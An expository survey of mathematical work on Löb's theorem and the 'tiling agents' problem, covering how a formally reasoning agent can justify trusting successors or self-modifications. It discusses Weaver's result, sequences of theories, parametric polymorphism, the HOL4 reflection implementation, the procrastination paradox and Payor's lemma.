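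For each starting number n, PA can prove the statement A(n) that the Goodstein sequence from n reaches 0. One way is to write out the whole calculation, but PA cannot prove that the calculation ends for every n. A better way is to formalize Goodstein's argument for the ordinals that n requires. A larger n may have a taller tower of exponents, which needs a longer proof, but a mechanical recipe produces the proof from n, and PA can prove that this recipe always works. PA therefore proves that for every n, PA proves A(n).

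Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove that A(n) holds for every n. As with the hydra game, an agent that reasons in PA therefore knows that it can prove A(n) for any number it is given, but it has no proof to act on if it must commit before it learns the number.

PA+1 proves the general statement about Goodstein sequences, as it does for hydras, so this gap is a limitation of PA. However, Weaver told MIRI that every consistent axiomatic system has statements that it can prove for each number but not in general. This alone doesn't settle whether a theory can meet the demand for reflectively coherent quantified belief, which applies only when the theory also proves that every case is provable. In his 2013 paper, he showed that in every theory an agent of this kind could use, some of these statements meet that condition too.

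### Weaver's proof

Let S be any theory that contains PA and has a mechanical list of axioms. Call S coherent if, whenever it proves "for every n, S proves A(n)", it also proves "for every n, A(n)". Weaver answers whether S can be coherent by taking A(n) to be the statement that the number n does not code a proof in S of 0 = 1.

S can prove that, for every number g, S proves A(g). To do this, S can argue by cases. If g does not code a proof of 0 = 1, a finite calculation confirms this, and S can reproduce the calculation, so S proves A(g). If g does code such a proof, then S is inconsistent and therefore proves every sentence, including A(g), which is false in this case. Weaver credits this step to Feferman's 1962 paper.

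If S were coherent, it would have to prove that A(g) holds for every g, meaning that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in S. S would then prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem it can do only if it is inconsistent. So no consistent theory of this kind is coherent.

The proof does not use the soundness schema. Weaver asks for something much weaker, that when S has proved that every case is provable, it should also prove the general statement. For a single sentence, the corresponding requirement is that S proves A whenever it proves □A. Every sound theory meets this requirement, because if it proves □A, then □A is true, so a proof of A exists. That proof may be too long to write down, as with the sentence R.

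When the statement is quantified, soundness no longer guarantees a proof. If S is sound and proves that every A(n) is provable, then every A(n) is provable and therefore true, but S may have no proof, however long, of the general statement that A(n) holds for every n. In the case of R, an agent with unlimited time could make up for the missing inference by writing out the proof. Here, it would have to check the cases one at a time and would never finish.

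Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claimed to have met this demand. Weaver did not discuss their claim, but his result contradicts it. For an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of its theory, reflectively coherent quantified belief is the condition that he proved no consistent theory can meet. The theories that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed are consistent, contain PA and have axioms that can be listed mechanically, so the proof applies to them and the claim, as stated, is wrong.

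The claim is close to a true one, which may explain why they made it. If a theory in their infinite sequence proves that the next theory proves every A(n), it can also prove that every A(n) holds. The same is true if it proves that PA proves every A(n), so it can prove that all Goodstein sequences reach 0. An agent that reasons in one of these theories can therefore prove the general statement whenever it has established that its successor would prove every case, but it may not be able to when it has established only that it would prove every case itself.

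## Trusting a successor without trusting oneself

A line of agents that begins in PA+2 ends two generations later in PA. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a line that never ends, and they and Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, found several ways to get one. In each, an agent can rely on proofs its successor has not yet found, even though the agent still lacks the soundness schema for its own theory.

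### An endless row of theories

The simplest idea is to use an infinite sequence of theories T<sub>0</sub>, T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub> and so on, where each T<sub>n</sub> consists of PA plus the soundness schema for T<sub>n+1</sub>. The diagonal lemma justifies this definition. An agent that reasons in T<sub>0</sub> could approve a successor that reasons in T<sub>1</sub>, which could approve one that reasons in T<sub>2</sub>, and so on.

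Unfortunately, all of these theories are inconsistent, because PA can prove that they have the same theorems. Let X be the sentence "for every n, T<sub>n</sub> and T<sub>n+1</sub> have the same theorems". Suppose PA proves X. Then PA proves that T<sub>1</sub> and T<sub>2</sub> have the same theorems, so adding the soundness schema for T<sub>1</sub> to PA yields the same theorems as adding the one for T<sub>2</sub>. The first addition gives T<sub>0</sub> and the second gives T<sub>1</sub>, so T<sub>0</sub> and T<sub>1</sub> have the same theorems. The same argument works for every neighbouring pair, so X is true. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. T<sub>0</sub> proves that T<sub>1</sub> is sound. Since T<sub>0</sub> also proves that the two have the same theorems, it proves its own soundness, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

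Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repair the row by making each soundness axiom conditional. T<sub>n</sub> now consists of PA plus, for every φ, the axiom "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then □φ → φ", where □ means provability in T<sub>n+1</sub>. ZF is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, which suffices for nearly all ordinary mathematics.

For any particular n, checking the condition takes a finite calculation, which PA can reproduce. So T<sub>0</sub> proves that 0 does not code a contradiction in ZF, and obtains the whole soundness schema for T<sub>1</sub>. T<sub>1</sub> does the same with the number 1 and obtains the schema for T<sub>2</sub>. If ZF is consistent, the check succeeds at every step, but PA cannot prove that it always succeeds, since that would amount to proving ZF consistent. The argument that the theories all have the same theorems therefore no longer works.

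The argument that the repaired theories are consistent starts by supposing that ZF is inconsistent. There is then a smallest number that codes a contradiction in ZF, say 1000. The condition fails at 1000, so the extra axioms of T<sub>1000</sub> have no effect, and T<sub>1000</sub> proves exactly what PA proves. T<sub>999</sub> then amounts to PA+1, T<sub>998</sub> to PA+2, and T<sub>0</sub> to PA+1000. ZF can prove that all of these theories are sound, and the same holds for any number in place of 1000. So ZF proves that if ZF is inconsistent, T<sub>0</sub> is consistent.

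Suppose T<sub>0</sub> were inconsistent. ZF could check the finite proof of the contradiction and conclude from the previous result that ZF is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T<sub>0</sub> is too. The consistency of the other theories follows in turn, because if T<sub>1</sub> were inconsistent, T<sub>0</sub> would prove both that T<sub>1</sub> is consistent and that it isn't.

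An agent that reasons in T<sub>0</sub> can therefore approve a successor whose program differs from its own by a single number. If the successor performs b, then T<sub>1</sub> proves b → G, and the agent's axioms let it infer that G results. It cannot reason this way about its own program, because its axioms do not include the soundness of T<sub>0</sub>, and by Löb's theorem it cannot prove this either.

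On immediate reflection, this agent is in the same position as the agent in PA+2. If it holds its own program to the standard it sets for new ones, it will change the 0 in its code to a 1. Once it runs the new program, it lacks a licence for that one too, so it changes the 1 to a 2. It continues this way without ever falling back to plain PA or reaching a program it can keep.

### What the row costs

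Every theory in the repaired row proves that ZF is inconsistent. Let I stand for "ZF is inconsistent", and suppose PA proves that every theory in the row proves I. Then T<sub>n</sub> proves that T<sub>n+1</sub> proves I. Reasoning in T<sub>n</sub>, assume that ZF is consistent. Then n does not code a contradiction in ZF, so the soundness schema for T<sub>n+1</sub> applies, and I follows. This contradicts the assumption, so T<sub>n</sub> proves I. This works for every n, and PA can carry out the argument. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that every theory in the row proves I, and the same steps then give a proof of I in each theory.

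T<sub>0</sub> thus proves that some number codes a contradiction in ZF, but it also proves of each particular number that it does not. These theorems do not contradict one another, because no single proof can cover all the numbers case by case. But if ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the theorem that such a number exists is false.

The false theorem can mislead an agent. Suppose its goal is to light a lamp, and a button starts a program that searches for a contradiction in ZF and lights the lamp when it finds one. T<sub>0</sub> proves that the search will succeed, so the agent presses the button and the lamp stays dark forever. The register agent would be safer because a consistent theory that contains PA cannot be wrong about a finite calculation. Reasoning in T<sub>0</sub>, it would still write 2 and 6.

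Fallenstein wrote *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* after a MIRI workshop in December 2013. It describes a sequence of true theories, worked out with Paul Christiano, in which each theory asserts less about the next one. Call the theories U<sub>0</sub>, U<sub>1</sub>, U<sub>2</sub> and so on. U<sub>n</sub> is PA plus the axiom "if n does not code a contradiction in ZFC, then U<sub>n+1</sub> is consistent". (ZFC is ZF with the axiom of choice, and is consistent exactly when ZF is.) An argument much like the one for the T<sub>n</sub> shows that these theories are consistent, so every added axiom is true and the theories are sound.

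Consistency is enough for goals that are Π<sub>1</sub> sentences. A Π<sub>1</sub> sentence states that every number passes some test that a finite calculation can carry out. "The file is intact at every step" is Π<sub>1</sub> if one can compute the file's state at any given step. If such a sentence is false, some number fails the test, and PA can prove this by calculation. So if U<sub>n+1</sub> proved a false Π<sub>1</sub> sentence, it would also prove the negation and be inconsistent. U<sub>n</sub> proves that U<sub>n+1</sub> is consistent, so it can infer any Π<sub>1</sub> sentence from the fact that U<sub>n+1</sub> proves it.

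An agent in U<sub>n</sub> can therefore approve a successor in U<sub>n+1</sub> when the goal is to keep something bad from ever happening. It cannot use the same reasoning for a goal such as "the lamp lights at some time". It also cannot approve its own program, even for Π<sub>1</sub> goals, because that would require a proof in U<sub>n</sub> that U<sub>n</sub> is consistent.

Each U<sub>n</sub> proves everything that U<sub>n+1</sub> proves, and also that U<sub>n+1</sub> is consistent. Each successor is therefore weaker than the last, as on the way down from PA+1000, but Fallenstein showed that by one standard measure they do not weaken without limit. Logicians rate theories by an ordinal that reflects how strong a form of induction they can justify. From each theory to the next, this ordinal either stays the same or falls. Since a sequence of ordinals cannot keep falling forever, it is constant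 from some point on. Fallenstein conjectured that every theory in the sequence has the same ordinal as PA, but had not had time to check.

### Parametric polymorphism

With a sequence of theories, each generation uses a slightly different theory from the last. Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented in their 2013 paper, lets every generation use the same theory.

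The method adds a new symbol κ (the Greek letter kappa) to the language of PA. It stands for some natural number, and the axioms don't determine which. The theory, K for short, consists of PA and a modified soundness schema, with one axiom for every sentence φ:

> If κ > 0 and K proves φ, then φ is true when κ − 1 replaces κ.

For example, if K proves "the file is intact for κ steps", this axiom gives "if κ > 0, the file is intact for κ − 1 steps". Like those of the inconsistent theory T*, K's axioms refer to provability in the theory itself, but they give only a weaker version of what K proves, with κ replaced by κ − 1.

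One can show by induction that K is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 fails, so every axiom in the schema is trivially true, and the rest of K is PA. Now suppose that all the axioms are true when κ is n. Then all of K's theorems are also true when κ is n. The schema amounts to this claim when κ is n + 1, so the axioms are true in that case too.

For a sentence that doesn't mention κ, such as 5 + 1 = 8, replacing κ changes nothing, and the axiom reduces to "if κ > 0, then □φ → φ". If K could prove κ > 0, it would have the ordinary soundness schema for all these sentences and so be inconsistent. It cannot prove κ > 0, because all its theorems are true when κ is 0.

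An agent must keep a file intact. At each step, it takes an action only after proving in K that, if it does, the file will be safe for κ steps, including the present one. Agent 1 acts at step 1 and considers building agent 2, which will act at step 2 by the same rule. To build agent 2, agent 1 must prove that the file will be safe for κ steps, starting with step 1.

If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, agent 1 first checks directly that building agent 2 does no harm during step 1. Agent 2 will act only on a proof in K that the file is safe for κ steps from step 2. By the modified schema, agent 1 can infer that the file is safe for κ − 1 steps from step 2. Adding step 1 gives κ safe steps, which licenses agent 1 to build agent 2. Agent 2 can use the same argument to build agent 3.

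The table follows three generations of agents, with κ equal to 3 for agent 1. Each agent has proved the same statement, that its action is safe for κ steps.

| Agent | Acts at step | Value of κ as agent 1's argument unfolds | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

By the time a fourth agent acts, κ has fallen to 0, and agent 1's argument doesn't cover that agent. An observer can still conclude that the file is safe forever, because K is sound for every value of κ, so the observer can read agent 1's theorem with κ as any number. Agent 1 cannot draw this conclusion from its theorem, because K has special axioms about κ, and a proof about κ is therefore not automatically a proof about every number.

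On immediate reflection, the agent can infer safety for one step fewer than it needs. Agent 1 knows that it will perform b only if K proves that b is safe for κ steps. From this it can infer only that b is safe for κ − 1 steps, because its own action starts now and it has no earlier step to add. By Löb's theorem, it cannot recover the missing step in general, because K can prove "if K proves that b is safe for κ steps, then b is safe for κ steps" only when K already proves that b is safe for κ steps.

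The agent doubts only the decision it is making now. It can still vouch for how its current program will run at step 2, since for this purpose its later self is no different from a successor.

### An implementation in HOL4

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented a related method in HOL4, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. HOL4 uses higher-order logic (HOL), which allows statements about all functions and all properties as well as all numbers. Ramana Kumar and other collaborators had already described HOL inside HOL4, including what counts as a proof and a model, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A model gives a theory's symbols meanings that make its axioms true.

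The work involves two copies of the same logic. Outer HOL is the logic in which HOL4 proves theorems, and inner HOL is the copy that those theorems are about. Earlier work had proved a soundness theorem in outer HOL, that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. But a statement can be true in a model without being true in its intended sense, because inner HOL's symbols are only syntax. A model may interpret the symbol for "next number", for example, in an unintended way.

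Fallenstein and Kumar's software builds a model in which the inner symbols have the meanings of their outer counterparts. Given an expression such as "the number after x", it proves that the inner version denotes, in this model, the counterpart of what the outer version denotes. It proves a theorem for each part of the expression, starting with the smallest parts and working upwards. Users can define new constants and types, and the software replays each definition inside the model. The software has about 1,800 lines of code and relies on about 1,000 lines of proof script.

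Given this model, the software can turn a sentence φ into a theorem of the form "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ". The theorem holds because anything inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL, including this one, where φ means the same as it does in outer HOL. This works even when φ is false, so outer HOL can prove "if inner HOL proves that 5 + 1 = 8, then 5 + 1 = 8". The register agent could not obtain this kind of assurance about its own theory.

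The theorem assumes that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which HOL cannot prove. Such a cardinal is an uncountable size of set that can't be reached by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by uniting a smaller number of smaller sets. The sets below this size form a model of set theory, which outer HOL uses to interpret inner HOL. Only outer HOL has the assumption, so proofs in inner HOL cannot use it. The reflection therefore works only once, much as PA+1 can prove that PA is sound but not that PA+1 is.

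Model polymorphism makes the reflection repeatable. In place of κ, it uses a number t of inaccessible cardinals nested one inside another. Fallenstein and Kumar describe an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an update, including the part that decides which updates to accept. For any system v, let Safe(t, v) mean that v, and whatever updates it permits, will behave safely for t updates. The initial system installs v only with a proof of this sentence:

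> For every t, if there are t nested inaccessibles, then Safe(t, v).

The theorem that they proved in HOL4 says that if inner HOL proves this sentence about v, then for every t, Safe(t, v) holds provided there are t + 1 nested inaccessibles. So the reflection costs one inaccessible. But showing that the initial system is safe for t + 1 updates requires only that each update it might install is safe for t further updates. The extra inaccessible and the extra update balance, and the initial system turns out to be safe for any t updates, given t nested inaccessibles. (Zero updates means simply running the initial system, which the programmers have to verify directly.)

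This conclusion has exactly the form of the test that the system applies to updates, and one can carry out the same reasoning in inner HOL. The system can therefore accept an exact copy of itself. This brings it closer to approving its own program than an agent in T<sub>0</sub>, which could accept only a program with a different number in it. But after proving that an update passes the test, the system can conclude that the update is safe for t updates only if it assumes one more inaccessible than the proof did. Like the agent that reasoned in K, it still cannot simply trust its own proofs.

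To conclude unconditionally that the system is safe, one must assume that t nested inaccessibles exist for every t. In ZFC, it is enough to assume a Mahlo cardinal, an inaccessible with as many inaccessibles below it as its own size. Set theorists do use this assumption, but it goes well beyond what the system's own proofs establish. Fallenstein and Kumar built and checked the machinery for producing these theorems. They left a working self-modifying system to future work and described the operating system only as an example.

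### Trust without prediction

The HOL4 theorem covers every update v that has the right proof, without specifying which one the system will install. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff required this kind of generality and called it the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who argued that people cannot foresee what much smarter minds will do. According to the principle, an agent's approval of a successor must not depend on working out the successor's actions in advance. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares extend this aim to future versions "far more intelligent than the current reasoner".

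In the register problem, for example, a parent might build a successor to search for the two numbers. It could approve the successor by running the search itself, finding 2 and 6, and checking that they work. This avoids Löb's theorem because the parent verifies one action without appealing to the soundness of anyone's theory. But by then the parent has solved the problem and doesn't need a successor. If the successor is faster or has found better methods, the parent may not be able to predict what it will do.

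A parent that follows the Vingean principle has to approve whichever action the successor takes, so it needs the soundness schema for every b on the list. The difficulty with Löb's theorem therefore comes from the Vingean principle.

An agent also cannot predict its next decision ahead of time by simulating its own program, because the simulation would take at least as long as deciding. To know beforehand that the decision will be a good one, the agent must rely on general facts about how it decides.

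### The procrastination paradox

This general kind of trust can fail even when every agent follows its rules. Suppose there is one agent for each of infinitely many time steps, and the goal is for at least one of them to press a button, no matter when. Agent n reasons in T<sub>n</sub>, a theory in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's repaired sequence. It presses the button unless it finds a proof that a later agent will. Assume it has time to find any reasonably short proof.

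Agent 0 reasons about agent 1 as follows:

1. Either agent 1 presses the button or it doesn't.
2. If agent 1 presses it, then an agent later than agent 0 presses it.
3. If agent 1 doesn't press it, then agent 1 has found a proof in T<sub>1</sub> that some agent later than agent 1 will.
4. T<sub>0</sub> has the soundness schema for T<sub>1</sub>, so in that case too, an agent later than agent 0 presses it.

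In either case, someone later presses the button, so agent 0 leaves it alone. Agent 1 finds the same proof about agent 2 and also leaves it alone, as does every later agent. No one ever presses the button, although each agent has proved that someone will.

A theorem of Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong generalises this. As stated in MIRI's write-up of the paradox, if every theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model of PA contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus extra "numbers" larger than all of these. In such a model, someone does press the button, but at one of these extra steps, which no clock will ever reach. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's repair of the row led to the false belief that ZF is inconsistent, but by this theorem, a condition that doesn't mention ZF would also leave theories that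 are false of the ordinary numbers.

Fallenstein's sound row avoids the paradox because "some later agent presses the button" is not a Π<sub>1</sub> sentence. Step 4 fails because an agent in U<sub>0</sub> knows that U<sub>1</sub> is consistent, but can't use this to infer that someone will press the button when U<sub>1</sub> proves it.

In parametric polymorphism, the fourth step would give only "if κ > 0, some later agent presses the button", and K cannot prove that κ > 0. More generally, K is sound for every value of κ, so it never proves that someone will press a button that no one ever presses. Adding a deadline doesn't bring the paradox back. If the goal is for someone to press within κ steps, an agent that waits has to allow for the case where κ is 0 and no time is left. Model polymorphism blocks the argument in the same way, because the next agent's proof holds only assuming one more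 inaccessible cardinal.

The paradox also affects agents that use probabilities. The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives the agents an oracle that answers questions about the likely output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Agent i must press the button if the probability that a later agent presses it is less than 1. Otherwise it may press or not. Let q<sub>i</sub> be the oracle's probability that agent i or some later agent presses. If q<sub>i</sub> were less than 1, the probability for the agents after i would be less than 1 too, so agent i would have to press, and q<sub>i</sub> would be 1. So every q<sub>i</sub> is 1. But then no agent has to press, and the oracle's answers remain consistent even if no agent does. Christiano's probabilistic logic, from which the oracles derive, fails in a similar way.

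One commenter on the post objected that the argument has no base case. Each agent shows that the button gets pressed if the next agent is right, but nothing starts the chain. In a finite universe with 100 agents, the last one can find no proof that a later agent will press the button, so it presses it. The other 99 all wait, and they are correct that a later agent will press it. Another commenter doubted that infinite cases like this one matter much for real agents.

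One reply in the same discussion was that even with infinite time, people see at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it, so a theory that misses this fails to capture how people reason. This seems right as a criticism of the theories, but it doesn't show that an agent with a real deadline would procrastinate forever.

For agents with no deadline, Fallenstein suggested requiring that sufficiently late actions make little difference to an agent's score. If pressing at step 0 is worth 1 and the value halves with each step of delay, an agent that waits loses at least half the possible score. The post offers this requirement as a possible route to a proof that such agents act well, but does not give the proof. The requirement rules out some goals that people may have. One participant asked whether a flourishing civilization that eventually dies out could, if it lasted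 long enough, be almost as good as one that lasts forever. Someone who answers no has a goal that the requirement excludes.

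## Changing the rule for action so that less has to be believed

The endless rows of theories and parametric polymorphism both change the theory in which an agent reasons. Another approach keeps the theory but loosens the criterion for action, so that the agent may act on something weaker than a proof that the action achieves its goal. At best, this satisfies the weak reading of reflective trust, because the agent still lacks the soundness schema.

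### Acting on the report of a proof

Weaver's machine may act once it has proved a sentence A in its theory T. Under this rule, it could not act on its assistant's report of a proof, or on its own knowledge that a very long proof exists. Weaver proposed fixing both cases by also letting the machine act once it has proved □A, the statement that A is provable in T. An observer who thinks T is sound can see that this is safe, because if T proves □A, then a proof of A exists, so A is true. The designers go through this reasoning once, and the machine only has to follow the rule.

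However, although the agent has to believe less before it acts under the new rule, more has to be true of T for its actions to succeed. Suppose the register agent's theory includes the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. The theory is still consistent, because by Gödel's second theorem PA cannot refute that axiom. Under the old rule the agent would still be safe, since a consistent theory that contains PA is never wrong about a finite calculation. Under the new rule it is not safe, because its theory proves that PA proves everything, and therefore that the theory itself does too. For example, it proves □(b → G), where b is writing 7 and 7. The agent then has a licence for every action on its list, and it may well lose 1,000.

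The repair also doesn't help a machine decide in advance whether to build a copy of itself. The machine can prove that the copy will perform b only if T proves □(b → G). It cannot use this to prove "building the copy achieves G", or to prove that this sentence is provable.

### How many boxes are enough

Even when □A counts as a licence, the machine may prove "A or □A" without proving either half, as it does when A is the consistency of PA. Weaver rejects the fix of telling the machine to ignore boxes, which would let it act on any sentence that becomes A when the boxes are erased. PA proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1. Erasing the boxes turns this into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which means that PA is inconsistent. A machine that ignored boxes could therefore start a search for a contradiction in PA and wait forever for the result, like the agent in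 T<sub>0</sub> with ZF.

Letting the machine act on a proof of A with any finite number of boxes in front doesn't help either, because it must still prove one particular sentence in the series. So the rule must accept a weaker statement. Let Q be the sentence "for some number k, A with k boxes in front is true", where k = 0 gives A itself. "A or □A" implies Q, so a machine that has proved "A or □A" can act if the rule accepts a proof of Q.

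The same difficulty then arises one level up. The machine may learn □Q, meaning that T proves that some number of boxes is enough, but without the soundness schema it cannot extract the number from that proof.

The diagonal lemma gives a case where this stops the machine permanently. Let A be a sentence equivalent in T to "T does not prove Q", where Q is built from A as before. Either A is true, in which case Q is true with k = 0, or T proves Q. So T proves "Q or □Q". But a sound T proves neither Q nor □Q. If it proved Q, then A would be false, and Q could be true only if □A, □□A or some longer sentence of this kind were true. For a sound T, any of these would mean that T proves A, but a sound T can't prove a false sentence. And if a sound T proved □Q, it would also prove Q, which we have just ruled out.

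One could let the machine act on □Q, □□Q and so on, or on the statement that □ⁿQ holds for some n. The same construction then produces a new sentence that the rule doesn't cover. This resembles the climb from T to T+1 and T+2, except that the list of licences grows while the theory stays the same.

### A criterion that licenses every action

One way to end the series is to let the criterion mention itself. Let A be the sentence b → G, and let the agent perform b once it has proved the following sentence, C:

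> A is true, or T proves C.

The diagonal lemma guarantees that such a sentence exists. C covers all the earlier cases, since A, □A, "A or □A" and □Q each imply it.

Unfortunately, T proves C for every action. Since □C is one of the two ways for C to be true, T proves □C → C, and so, by Löb's theorem, T proves C. This argument doesn't use A, so it also applies when b is writing 5 and 1. The register agent would find a proof of C, write the two numbers and lose 1,000.

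T's conclusion is correct. C is true of the bad action because T proves C, which is enough to satisfy the second half. But the criterion can be met without anything good ever happening. The agents in the procrastination paradox had a similar problem, because each could rely on a later agent to press the button and no one had to press it.

A program can also get into this kind of loop when its criterion does not refer to itself explicitly. Consider a self-driving car with a correct map and a correct description of its own decision procedure. The fast route would get it to its destination at 1 pm and the slow route at 2 pm. The car's programmers have given it an odd way of choosing:

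1. List every sentence of the form "if the car takes the fast route, it arrives at this time, and if it takes the slow route, it arrives at that time". With arrival times of 1, 2 and 3 pm to choose from, there are nine.
2. Shuffle the list.
3. Search for a proof of each sentence in turn, up to a million characters long.
4. On finding a proof, take the route to which the proved sentence gives the earlier arrival time.

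Suppose the first sentence after the shuffle is P: "if the car takes the fast route, it arrives at 3 pm, and if it takes the slow route, it arrives at 2 pm". The car can reason that if P has a proof, its procedure will find the proof and choose the slow route. It will then arrive at 2 pm, so the second half of P is true. The first half is also true, because the car doesn't take the fast route, and in ordinary logic a conditional with a false condition is true. The car has now proved □P → P. By Löb's theorem it can prove P, so it takes the slow route and arrives an hour later than it could have. (Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but there are versions for bounded proofs, so a limit on length prevents this only if it is too tight.)

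Decision theorists call this the 5-and-10 problem, after a version in which an agent can take a $5 or a $10 bill and takes the $5. As with C, everything the car proved is true. P would have been false if the car had taken the fast route, and the car didn't take that route because it had proved P. The register agent avoids this problem because it considers one action at a time. A proof of b → G leads it to perform b, so the proof cannot make b → G true by making b false.

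### Payor's lemma

A proof that makes its own conclusion true can also be useful, provided that the conclusion is a good one. Designers have used such proofs to get programs to cooperate. Each program reads the others' source code and cooperates if it can prove that they will cooperate too, and Löb's theorem then supplies the proof. Payor, who works on AI and formal verification, found this unsatisfying as a model of how the players make a choice. His alternative rests on a lemma about the same box:

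> If T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x.

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains the lemma by letting x be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. Then □x → x means that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it will. Critch calls this trustworthiness, in a sense limited to cooperation. The lemma's assumption is that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it is trustworthy, and its conclusion, proved in six lines, is that the group cooperates.

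| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | A conditional is true if its conclusion is |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Necessitation and distribution, from line 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | The assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | Necessitation, from line 4 |
| 6 | x | Lines 3 and 5 |

The proof of Löb's theorem constructs the self-referential sentence L and uses internal necessitation, the rule that □A implies □□A, but Payor's proof does neither. Critch's earlier post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) estimates that Payor's approach makes a proof of group cooperation about three times shorter.

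The post applies the lemma to three agents. Let x be the statement that everyone cooperates, and let □ mean that all three agents have a proof. Each agent cooperates if it can prove □x → x, meaning that everyone cooperates if all three have a proof that everyone does. If all three can prove this, then everyone cooperates. So □(□x → x) → x holds, which is the assumption of the lemma, and it follows that all three cooperate.

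This rule raises a worry similar to the one about the self-driving car. The sentence □x → x is true if x has no proof, so an agent that proved there was no argument for cooperation would then cooperate. Commenters on the post noticed this and found it harmless. A theory that proved x has no proof would also prove its own consistency, because an inconsistent theory proves everything. By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can do so.

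When □ means provability in T, Payor's lemma yields nothing that Löb's theorem doesn't. Demski (2025), in *Comparing Payor & Löb*, points out that □(□x → x) is then equivalent to □x, so the assumptions of the two results are equivalent. He expects this equivalence to fail for agents that reason with probabilities, and thinks Payor's version is easier to adapt. When cooperation relies on Löb's theorem, a small difference in the strength of the agents' theories can decide whether they cooperate, even if each agent is nearly certain that both theories are sound.

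The lemma has a narrow use for an agent judging itself. It applies when the agent can make x true by acting on a proof, as with "this agent cooperates", but no decision by the agent can make 5 + 1 equal 8. The lemma also doesn't show that x is worth making true. Suppose x is the sentence "this agent writes 5 and 1", and the agent is built to write them when it proves □x → x. The same six lines of proof would lead it to write them. A commenter on Demski's post observed that if x is bad, having □x → x amounts to a harmful fatalism. The self-driving car had that property with respect to P.

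### A program that accepts its own copy

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, returns to the problem of approving successors, using a puzzle from *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. Someone asks a program either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts as its successor another program whose source code it can read. The designer wants every program in every line of accepted successors to take the chocolate. The designer also wants the program to accept a broad range of successors, which rules out the safe policy of refusing them all.

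Payor first defines a program as good if it takes the chocolate and so does every program in any finite line of accepted successors that begins with it. His first design takes the chocolate, and accepts a program Y if T proves that Y is good. If T is sound, this design is itself good, but T cannot prove that it is, so the design rejects its own copy. The proof would require T to prove "if T proves that Y is good, then Y is good" for every Y. When Y refuses the chocolate, T can prove that Y is not good, so the required sentence amounts to "T is consistent", which T cannot prove.

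His second design changes the test. Call a program certified if it meets two conditions:

- it takes the chocolate;
- for every successor it accepts, T proves that the successor is certified.

The definition refers to itself, but only inside a statement about what T proves, so it can be constructed with the diagonal lemma. The second design takes the chocolate and accepts exactly the programs that T proves are certified.

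To decide whether to accept its own copy, the program looks for a proof that the copy is certified. The copy meets the first condition because it takes the chocolate. The second condition is that every successor the copy accepts has a proof that it is certified, and the copy's rule requires such a proof. T can prove this directly from the code, so the program accepts the copy. The program only has to show that a proof of certification will exist for each successor when the copy accepts it, without showing now that all later programs will be safe.

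From the fact that the copy is certified, T can prove that the copy takes the chocolate, but not that later descendants do. About the copy's successor, T can prove only that there is a proof that it takes the chocolate, and about the program after that, only that there is a proof that there is a proof. Each generation adds a box, meaning another "there is a proof that". An observer who thinks T is sound can remove the boxes one by one and conclude that every generation takes the chocolate.

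The observer need not assume that T is fully sound if a finite calculation settles which programs take the chocolate and confirms each acceptance. Call the second design program 1 in a line of programs. If program 2 refused the chocolate, T would be inconsistent. If program 3 refused, T would prove itself inconsistent, and so on. The observer needs to assume only that none of these is true of T.

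The definition of "certified" resembles the criterion C, which licensed every action, but it joins its two halves with "and" where C used "or". With "and", the sentence D becomes "A is true, and T proves D", which T proves exactly when it proves A. A proof of D gives a proof of A, because A is one half of D. Conversely, if T proves A, then D reduces to a sentence that asserts its own provability, like Henkin's, and T proves it by Löb's theorem. D therefore can't license an action unless T proves A. Similarly, a program that takes the chocolate but accepts a successor that refuses it fails Payor's test. To certify the first program, T would have to prove that T proves the second one certified. Since T also proves that the second program is not certified, it would in effect have to prove its own inconsistency.

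Any two properties that satisfy the circular definition in Payor's post are provably equivalent in T. If T proves that two such properties agree on all programs, then any program with one property has the proofs that the other requires, so the properties agree. T can formalize this argument, so it proves that if the agreement is provable, the properties agree. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that they agree. A reader of the post had worried that many different properties might satisfy the definition, in which case a program could trust its exact copy but not a variant built around another version of the property. The reader withdrew the objection because of this argument.

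The new design accepts the first design and every program that the first design would accept. But it does not accept a program that applies Weaver's loosened rule to successors, accepting Y on a proof that a proof of Y's certification exists. To certify such a program, T would have to be able to remove one of the boxes, and by Löb's theorem a sound T cannot do this in general. So the new design can accept its own copy but not a copy with Weaver's repair added, although an observer who trusts T would consider both safe.

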